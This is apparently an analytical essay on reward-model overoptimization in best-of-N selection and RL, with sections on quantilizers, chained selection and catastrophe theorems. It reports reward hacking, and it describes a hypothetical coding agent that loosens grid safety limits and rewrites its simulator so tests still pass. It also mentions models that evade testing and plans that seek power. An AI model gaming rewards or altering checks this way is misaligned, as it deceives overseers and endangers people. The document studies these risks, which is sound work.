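For the five answers about the sky, smoothed selection at T = 0.1 returns the wrong answer that scored 0.8 70% of the time and the correct one that scored 0.7 26% of the time. At T = 0.3, it returns them 42% and 30% of the time, but it also returns one of the two lowest-scoring answers 13% of the time. Smoothing lowers quality somewhat whenever the scorer is right.

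As N grows with T fixed, the distribution of returned answers approaches the exponentially tilted distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-N distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/N. Reducing this bound to 0.1 nats takes about 65 draws at T = 0.3 and about 55,000 at T = 0.1. The paper also proves that the error generally cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/N.

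Aminian and colleagues bound how far the rule can move from the base model. For scores between 0 and R,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-R/T}},$$

which stays below R/T for every N. With R = 1 and T = 0.3, soft best-of-N can therefore never apply more than 3.3 nats, the same as ordinary best-of-75. Quality may still decline on the way to this limit, but the pressure on the scorer's errors cannot keep growing.

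Aminian and colleagues also derive upper bounds on regret. These suggest that an intermediate temperature can be better than best-of-N when the proxy is inaccurate, but a lower upper bound does not prove that the regret itself is lower. They tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B with prompts designed to expose unsafe behavior, using a language model to judge true quality. With Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, as the weak scorer, quality fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The strong scorer, ArmoRM, is about the same size, so size alone does not explain the difference between the scorers.

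### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a selection rule that makes the number of draws random. The program draws one answer, then k more, where k is sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring answer.

The probability that all the additional draws fall below quantile u is e^(−μ(1−u)), since a Poisson number of draws with mean μ includes an average of μ(1−u) above u. Multiplying by u, the probability that the first draw also falls below it, and differentiating gives the density ratio:

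$$\text{density ratio at quantile } u = (1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson is close to an exponential tilt by rank, which gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. At the same win rate, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilt.

Best-of-Poisson improves little on best-of-N in practice, because best-of-N already comes within one percentage point of the best possible win rate. It allows finer adjustment, since μ can take any value while N must be a whole number. But it does not protect against a bad scorer, and quality can still rise and then fall as μ grows, as it can with best-of-N.

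### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

To choose N or μ, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that needs both the proxy reward and the true reward for a set of answers. It replaces each proxy reward with its quantile u and works with Q(u), the average true reward at that quantile. For best-of-N, it looks for the N at which the slope of average true reward is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

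The factor 1 + N log u is positive for roughly the top 1/N of answers and negative for the rest. A slightly larger N moves probability from the rest to the top, so the slope is zero when the two groups have the same weighted average quality. The algorithm solves for this N numerically and rounds it to a whole number.

In an example from the paper, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Scaled so that the best answer is worth 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12 and best-of-13, and 0.32 for best-of-80. The equation gives an optimal N of √156, or about 12.5.

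HedgeTune relies on the theorem that average true reward has at most one turning point, which does not hold for every scorer. Even a single turning point can be a minimum. With some of the small reward models that Khalaf and colleagues trained, quality fell first and rose later, a pattern they call "reward grokking". Computing the whole curve would therefore be safer, and the estimator from WebGPT does this with the same proxy and true rewards that HedgeTune requires.

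Khalaf and colleagues first tested their methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy that they had reversed for the highest-ranked summaries. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N at its best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50. Both rules used the same N, so only soft best-of-N was tuned in this comparison.

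In the tests with trained reward models, tuned soft best-of-N could match the peak reward of the other two rules, and its quality then stayed almost flat as N increased. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, a single draw was best. These tests suggest that finding the right amount of selection matters more than choosing among the three rules.

### Using several reward models

An earlier idea was to improve the score itself by training several reward models and combining their scores. An ensemble can use the average score, the lowest score, or an average with a penalty for disagreement. The last two are conservative, because an answer ranks highly only if every model gives it a high score. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with best-of-N in 2023 and found that they helped reduce overoptimization.

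Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more limited conclusion, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." One reason is that the models in an ensemble can share a bias. If five reward models are trained on the same comparisons and all overrate confident answers, they will all score a confident wrong answer too highly, and neither their average nor their disagreement will reveal the error.

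Ensembles also require several trained models, and every candidate needs a score from each. Some later work uses a single reward model instead. Yu and colleagues adapt an idea from reinforcement learning, where programs sometimes earn a "curiosity" bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Their method turns the bonus into a penalty, lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers without changing the reward model. This helps if the reward model's errors mostly affect unusual answers. However, it may also penalize an unusually good answer, and it cannot correct a bias that also affects typical ones.

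### The information needed for tuning

None of these methods can be tuned reliably from proxy rewards alone. Two tasks can have the same answers and proxy scores but different true rewards. In one, the scores might match true reward exactly, while in the other, the top 1% of answers by score are terrible. A larger N always helps in the first task and eventually does harm in the second, but an operator who sees only answers and scores cannot tell the tasks apart.

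| Rule | Setting | Effect of raising N alone | Information needed to choose the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | Can lower quality indefinitely | Coverage and scoring error, or true rewards for high-scoring answers |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Guaranteed level stays fixed | Coverage and mean squared error, or true quality at several values of β |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M | Quality levels off | Coverage and pairwise error, or true quality at several values of M |
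| Soft best-of-N | T | Quality levels off | True quality at several temperatures |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | Not applicable, since μ sets the average number of draws | True rewards for high-scoring answers |
| Ensemble with best-of-N | N and any penalty for disagreement | Can still lower quality | True rewards, especially where the models agree |

An operator can use theoretical rules, such as increasing the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of preference data, to adjust a known optimum but not to find the first one. Finding it requires true rewards for a calibration set, obtained from people, exact checks or a much better scorer. If a language model provides these rewards, the result is only as good as that model's judgment.

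The operator should label mostly high-scoring answers. At N = 100, about 99% of returned answers come from the top 4.5% by score, so labeling at random would waste most of the effort. The operator can then estimate quality at several values of N and choose the smallest N whose quality is close to the peak. The quality curve is often flat near its peak, so this choice usually loses little quality while saving computation and leaving some margin for errors that the calibration set missed.

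A single N is still a compromise between prompts, since more sampling helped on some of the problems Yano and colleagues studied and hurt on others. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where the decline starts for an individual prompt, because an operator who had the true rewards for its answers would not need the proxy.

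## Is a bit of selection comparable to a bit of reinforcement learning?

A bit of selection is generally not comparable to a bit of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, and those changes add to the KL divergence as much as useful ones do. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality. When they compared the two methods by proxy reward instead, the results looked much more alike.

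### Training against the same score

Best-of-N always draws its candidates from the base model. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, each weight update changes the model that generates the next answers, so the changes accumulate over many steps. Researchers have no formula for the resulting divergence, so they estimate it from answers sampled from the trained model.

Gao and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same setup as in their best-of-N experiments. Gold reward again rose and then fell, but it followed a different law:

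$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, but α and β have different values from those for best-of-N. This law has log d where the best-of-N law has d. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-N.

The formula probably fails near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this defect, but they extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. The evidence for this formula is also weaker than for the best-of-N formula, which predicted results that the team had not yet collected.

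Quality rose and then fell over a much larger divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. At the same proxy reward, however, the two methods had similar gold rewards. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-N's gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

Many training setups subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In these experiments, a larger penalty made the divergence level off earlier but did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

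They also used their law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh data during training. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that d adds up across rounds. Under that assumption, two rounds of 4 nats each would end 16 nats from the base model rather than 8.

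### Why equal divergence can mean different things

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. To see why, sort all possible answers into narrow bands of nearly equal score. The divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{between bands}) + \text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{within bands}).$$

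The divergence between score bands reflects how far the scores have moved, while the divergence within bands reflects changes in the mix of answers that score about the same. Best-of-N produces almost no divergence within bands because it treats equally ranked answers alike, but training can produce a lot.

Suppose that at ten places in an answer, the base model chooses at random between two equally good words, and training makes it always choose the first. This adds 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence from the base model without changing any reward. Best-of-N would need about 2,800 samples to reach the same divergence.

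Training can greatly change the answers to a few prompts while the average divergence stays small. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about the dose of a drug, and training makes the model always give a wrong dose that the base model would give once in a million answers. The divergence is 13.8 nats on those prompts but only 0.014 nats averaged over all prompts. Best-of-2 has a larger divergence, 0.19 nats, but it could at most double the frequency of the wrong dose.

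KL divergence works much better as a common unit for methods that only reweight answers by score. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues where quality peaks at the 92nd percentile of scores, best-of-12 has an average true reward of 0.68, and an exponential tilt by the same score with the same divergence (1.57 nats) has 0.67. At the divergence of best-of-80, both have 0.32. The data-scaling law from Aouad and colleagues also held for both methods.

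In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty belongs with these methods because the distribution that maximizes average reward minus the penalty is the exponential tilt. An ideally trained model would therefore have at least as high an average proxy reward as best-of-N at the same divergence. Real training often falls short of this ideal, and Aminian and colleagues note that best-of-N has often had better win rates than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at a given divergence.

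### Training directly on preferences

Some methods train without a separate reward model, using pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. By 2024, these methods were popular alternatives to reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of them, DPO, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings for how close a model had to stay to its starting point. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

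With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Many runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A correction for length bias did not prevent the decline.

The reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence. But a quadratic function of d, the form of the best-of-N law, fit about equally well. These results therefore give little reason to think training and selection follow fundamentally different laws.

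### Newer comparisons

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning on small Qwen and Llama models, using two 8-billion-parameter reward models for the gold reward. They put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale, then calculated what share of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the model and the proxy. Gold reward mostly leveled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to their KL penalty.

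They also stripped the formatting from answers and scored them again. With a Qwen model and a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward that training had added. The trained model had apparently learned to exploit formatting. Best-of-N selection from the original model showed no such effect with up to 256 samples, although a larger N might have revealed one.

Other learned habits depended on the proxy. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against the Llama proxy did so much less often but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues did not run these tests on answers chosen by best-of-N, so the results do not show whether selection would have avoided these problems.

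Scoring errors can affect the two methods differently. With best-of-N, an error can never raise the average true reward, because an exact score already picks the best answer in every batch. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors can help in policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. During training, probability can concentrate on mediocre answers and stall progress for a long time, so a score that underrates them may speed up learning.

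Training can also make later selection less useful, so the pressure from training and the pressure from selection cannot simply be added. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-N quality at large N after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. A plausible reason for the drop is that the trained model produces less varied answers. The paper's remedy is to train the model for the highest score among several answers instead of the average score.

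### Is training riskier at equal proxy reward?

Alignment researchers debated this question in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022). The commenter davidad argued that filtering finished answers is safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text, looking well reasoned correlates with being right. In davidad's view, filtering preserves much of this correlation, while reinforcement learning optimizes for appearance alone and can break it.

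Erik Jenner illustrated the argument with two normal variables. Suppose one is how convincing an answer looks, the other is how accurate it is, and their correlation is 0.5. Choosing the most convincing of 1,000 answers raises convincingness by 3.24 standard deviations and accuracy by 1.62. Training could instead raise convincingness by the same amount without changing accuracy.

Sam Marks described how this might happen inside a model. Suppose one component produces true and persuasive answers and another produces answers that are only persuasive. If the second is better at persuasion, training for persuasiveness may lead the model to use only that component. Paul Christiano replied that the example depends on a model that cannot produce the distribution that filtering would give. Marks himself doubted that this mechanism explained the overoptimization seen in practice, since best-of-N overoptimizes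 too.

Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should lead to the exponential tilt, and that he saw no general reason for this to be worse than best-of-N. Jenner's example supports him if training works ideally. A tilt that raises convincingness by 3.24 also raises accuracy by 1.62, with a KL divergence of 5.25 nats. Raising convincingness by the same amount without raising accuracy requires 7.0 nats, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the correlation. The danger is that training misses this optimum, and davidad expected ordinary gradient descent to have trouble reaching it.

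Even an ideal tilt can be worse than filtering if the score has huge errors. LawrenceC, another commenter, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores between 0 and 100 and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Picking at random among sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. A tilt strong enough to raise the average score of the ordinary sentences by even one point would return it almost every time.

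Jenner suggested that filtering may seem safer than training only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's scores. Rohin Shah expected filtering to suffer more from extreme outputs, because it can reach high scores only by sampling further into the tail.

Shlegeris cited the similar proxy and gold curves from Gao and colleagues, though he did not consider them strong evidence about the long term. According to davidad, the more important gap was between a rater's quick approval and the judgment of a research group with unlimited time, which that experiment did not measure. The curves are still the most direct evidence on this question, and they show no large difference in risk at equal proxy reward. In practice, though, training can go much further than best-of-N. LawrenceC pointed out that training often produces sentences more than 30 nats from the base model, and best-of-N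 would need over ten trillion samples to match that.

### Bits as a general unit of optimization

Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on how improbable it is to do at least as well without optimization, is meant to apply to any optimizer. It avoids one problem with KL divergence, because changes that don't affect the ranking of outcomes add no bits, but it raises three other problems.

The number of bits depends on the baseline. If an answer of a certain quality appears once in a million draws from a raw language model but once in four from a fine-tuned one, it represents about 20 bits of optimization relative to the raw model and 2 relative to the fine-tuned one. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that choosing the baseline is most of the problem, and that an observer who could predict everything would never see any optimization. The reply was that the measure is meant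 to capture how surprising a result would be if no optimizer were present. Bits from selection and bits from training are therefore comparable only if they are measured against the same baseline.

The measure also doesn't account for the resources a search uses. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), Tim Tyler pointed out that exhaustive search would therefore usually rank as the best algorithm. Shane Legg added that a tiny target can be trivial to find if the search space has a simple structure. For example, finding the whole number closest to zero is as easy in the range −1,000,000 to 1,000,000 as in the range −1,000 to 1,000, but it counts as 21 bits in the larger range and 11 in the smaller one.

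Yudkowsky answered that optimization power is different from both the difficulty of a problem and the intelligence used to solve it. To measure intelligence, he would divide optimization power by the resources used. Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had offered bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and very simple programs could get enormous scores. Selection and training also use compute at different times. Best-of-N has to generate N samples for every prompt, while a trained model has already used the extra compute during training and can produce a similar answer with one sample.

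Bits measure how rare a result is, not how much better it is. The post *how to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better. Commenters replied that the small gain comes from the problem and isn't a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most the remaining 1%.

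*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to include value by measuring the share of the default expected value, counted from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. That version failed because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measured optimization arbitrarily small.

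## Could selection alone draw a catastrophic output from a weak model?

A single round of best-of-N is very unlikely to return a catastrophic output if the base model almost never writes one, because selection makes any output at most N times as likely. This limit is much weaker when selections are chained, because each choice builds on the last and the factors of N multiply. A few hundred draws can then produce an output that the base model would practically never write in a single attempt.

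### A ceiling on rare harms

If the base model produces a catastrophic output with probability p, best-of-N returns one with probability at most Np. This holds for every scorer, because best-of-N raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of N. With p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 10,000, the chance is at most 10⁻⁵ per selection.

An operator who runs a million such selections could still get about ten catastrophic outputs. The selections draw ten billion candidates in total, about ten of which are catastrophic, and the worst possible scorer would return nearly all of the catastrophic ones. A million single draws would yield 0.001 catastrophic outputs on average.

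With most scorers, the probability would stay far below this limit. If the score is unrelated to harm, the probability stays at p for every N, and a scorer that gives harmful outputs lower scores reduces it. The probability gets close to Np only if the catastrophic outputs rank well inside the top 1/N, as the rare outputs that fool the scorer do in the earlier example.

Showing that p is small enough is hard. If n draws from the base model contain no catastrophic output, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take about three billion clean draws, and someone would have to check each one. The tests would also have to represent later use. *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has a reason not to start manipulating until testing is over, so clean tests would be weak evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

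### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed building AI systems around a guarantee of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's "quantilizer", which ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. That distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

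Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the quantilizer never takes the others. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. If hidden costs are never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_a p_{\text{quantilizer}}(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

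A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% (q = 0.01) therefore has an average hidden cost at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, so the limit for best-of-100 is also 100 times. The earlier threshold rule, which draws answers until one reaches a fixed score, is a quantilizer when a fraction q of the base distribution's answers reach that score.

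Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility under a given cap on the density ratio, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left. Best-of-N's win rate is still only slightly below that of the threshold rule for the same average number of draws.

Without a cap, there is no guarantee, because all the hidden cost could come from the action a rule favors most, as *When to use quantilization* explains. Always taking the highest-scoring action can therefore be arbitrarily bad. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions does not fix this, because the rule still tends to settle on one action.

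*Embedded Agency* illustrates the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected every apple. If the heap holds 10,000 apples, someone who draws 100 at random and keeps the best-looking one gets the rotten apple at most 1% of the time.

### Objections to the guarantee

According to MIRI, quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution. They also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

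Hidden benefits can also cancel out hidden harms in the base average, so that average doesn't limit how much harm selection can do. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden good and another 1% do 100 units of hidden harm, so the average is zero. If the top 10% of actions contains all the harmful ones and none of the beneficial ones, picking from it loses 10 units on average. If the effects were a million units instead of 100, the average loss would be 100,000, and the base average would still be zero.

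*When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee. It treats this as the realistic case for fully autonomous systems with general tasks, whose actions can have complicated long-term effects. Quantilizing might still suit narrower tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. This objection concerns the average value of the results. The probability of a catastrophic output is still at most Np.

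*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a quantilizer made from a language model, in which an operator prompts the model to write as a good and extremely capable person, draws many answers and keeps the best. With more draws, the operator might find the best idea a biologist could have on the best day of their career, but might also find text in which the model plays a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The post concludes that selection makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful, and that it takes too many samples for a small gain in optimization.

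A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worried more about unsafe training data than about filtering. The arithmetic supports this concern, because if the base model writes something catastrophic once in 1,000 answers, the ceiling on the chance that best-of-1,000 returns a catastrophic answer is 100%, so the ceiling provides no protection.

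Selection can also change the base distribution. In a discussion below *When to use quantilization*, commenters consider hiring a teacher at random from those whose students' test scores exceed a threshold. This works if only a limited amount of good performance is fake. If every teacher learns to exploit the tests, the old distribution no longer describes the candidates. Likewise, calculating the ceiling Np requires the value of p for the model as it behaves now.

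### Chained selections

When selection is repeated, the risk can add up rather than compound. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions, each the best of 10 candidates, and the base model's chance of a catastrophic action is at most 10⁻⁹ in every situation the agent reaches. The total chance is then at most 20 × 10 × 10⁻⁹, or one in five million.

Selection can have a much larger effect when a catastrophe needs several steps and best-of-10 is applied at each one. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and best-of-10 can raise each of them up to tenfold, so twenty selections can make a sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely. The KL divergence can reach 20 × (log 10 − 9/10), or about 28 nats. A single selection among complete sequences would need about 4 trillion samples to reach the same divergence, whereas selecting at each step needs only 200 samples of individual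 steps.

Suppose a harmful plan consists of 20 particular steps, and the base model writes each step with probability 1/10 given the earlier ones. A single draw then produces the whole plan with probability 10⁻²⁰. The table assumes that the scorer always ranks the harmful step first. Its last column gives the maximum probability of getting the plan by selecting once among complete plans, when the number of plans drawn equals the total number of candidate steps drawn in the chain.

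| Candidates per step | Steps drawn | Chance of the plan with chained selection | Ceiling for one selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.019% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 30 | 600 | 42% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 | 2,000 | 99.9% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Selection makes the plan more likely in this example only because the scorer favors the harmful steps. If the scores were unrelated to those steps, the plan's probability would stay at 10⁻²⁰. A weak base model therefore does not guarantee a weak system. If the scorer can recognize a good next step that the model writes only one time in ten, the scorer and model together can produce plans far beyond the model's own ability.

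Selection at one step can also change how common harmful outputs are at later steps. It might steer a program into a situation where the base model often takes a dangerous next step. Tests on the base model's ordinary outputs would rarely reach that situation, so they would underestimate the risk.

An operator can restore the original ceiling by selecting once among complete plans, but then needs far more samples for the same gain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm. It assumes the costs are independent, and a plan whose steps are harmless separately but catastrophic together seems to break that assumption.

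Selection can also compound through training. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described training a model on its own outputs so that its typical results improve over time. The target could then stay modest, such as the work of a pretty good biologist, while the standard for "pretty good" rises. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer.

If a model learned to imitate best-of-10 exactly, choosing the best of 10 answers from the new model would be the same as best-of-100 from the original. Twenty such rounds would amount to best-of-10²⁰, or about 45 nats. This exceeds the 28 nats of the 20-step chain because every round selects complete answers by the same score. Real training would imitate the selected answers imperfectly, so the result could be higher or lower.

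### When more optimization becomes catastrophic

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, an agent with no limit on its search. In the paper's model, a designer supplies a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. The agent knows how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, the "contemporary value", is the highest average true reward a policy can get if it is chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

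The second baseline, the "primordial value", is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Performance is catastrophic if average true reward falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines. The definition therefore covers any sufficiently large loss relative to harmless incompetence, not only human extinction.

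Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

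### How many bits does a safe objective need?

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's performance is to reach the safety threshold V†:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

r* is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy, and Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v. The primordial value V̄ is the average true reward, and σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation. The attainability p_att is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for.

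A simplified case from the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and only one in 1,000 will be attainable, but the designer does not know which. We can sort the outcomes into 1,000 groups, exactly one of which will be attainable. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in every group where the designer wants the agent to be safe. Making the agent safe half the time takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or about 2,300 bits. With less information, the agent would be safe less than half the time, which is worse than random behavior if, say, 90% of policies are safe.

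For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough to select one. Needing terabytes to do so would imply that safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all possible strings of data, most of which are noise, but it is much less obvious that they are that rare among the outcomes a company's software could cause.

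With less extreme numbers, the requirement looks manageable. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and one outcome in a million is attainable, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. One pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, so meeting the bound with comparisons alone would take at least 4 million of them. But reward models usually start from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which also contains information about what people want.

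### The assumption of independent rewards

The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad has learned nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Learned reward models can give useful scores to new answers only because similar answers tend to have similar value.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem that sorts outcomes into groups, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p_att refers to reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If all outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, reaching the group is no easier than reaching one particular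 outcome.

That is an extreme case too. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/1,000 independently of the others. At least one of them is attainable 63% of the time, so the multiplier 1/p_att falls from 1,000 to 1.6. A single group that the agent can almost always reach, such as leaving everything roughly as it was, would bring the multiplier down to about 1. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information, although specifying one could still be hard.

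The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are independent of which outcomes are attainable. In practice, people build backups, laws and safety equipment to make good outcomes easier to reach and bad ones harder.

Best-of-N from a weak model is also far from the theorem's agent, which finds the best possible policy and knows its consequences. Selection would approach that agent only if the base model gave every policy some probability, N were astronomically large, and the scorer could predict what each policy would do. The theorem gives reason to worry about that limit, but it does not imply danger at N = 10,000.

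### A little optimization can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can do better than none. They start from P₀, an even spread over the best policies chosen without information, and let the agent choose the distribution P that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The solution is an exponential tilt of P₀, and a larger λ means more optimization pressure. For any positive information budget, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ raise average true reward above the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others.

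The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law" because too little optimization gains nothing and, under the conditions of the main theorem, too much is catastrophic. Quality similarly rose and then fell in the best-of-N experiments, although a fall in answer quality is much milder than a catastrophe. The law gives no method for finding the right proxy or λ, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

Limiting λ also limits rare harms, just as limiting N does. If proxy rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can become more than e^(2λ) times as likely, which is a factor of about 55 at λ = 2. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether systems trained with early stopping and then deployed with fixed weights are safe.

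### Does dangerous search need a goal-directed model?

Some researchers argue that strong search is dangerous even if no part of the system has desires. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger argues that the danger lies in plans that achieve very hard goals. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all plans that could be written down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn, and knowing only that it would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious task, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation. He expects carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that gather resources and remove threats are more likely to succeed.

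This argument is compatible with the ceiling Np. Suppose one plan in a billion from a base model would succeed at a hard task, and 90% of the successful plans are dangerous. Best-of-10,000 then returns a dangerous successful plan at most 0.0009% of the time, but it is also nearly useless for the task, because it returns a successful plan of any kind at most 0.001% of the time. With three billion draws and a scorer that recognizes success, selection returns a successful plan 95% of the time and a dangerous successful plan about 86% of the time.

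The important quantity is therefore the share of successful plans that are dangerous, under the distribution the program actually samples from. Bensinger's figure of speech gives every writable plan some weight, while a language model is much more likely to produce plans like those people write. He expects this difference to matter little for systems capable enough to do such tasks, because he thinks a system that successfully imitated humans at that level would do so through an alien kind of optimization process. That argument is less convincing for a weak model.

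John Wentworth makes a similar case in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation about an AI that only writes plans for curing cancer. He argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring power in ways hostile to human values, so the difficulty is in the search itself. People could inspect the plans before using them, but they might not recognize the bad ones and might have to read a huge number to find a good one.

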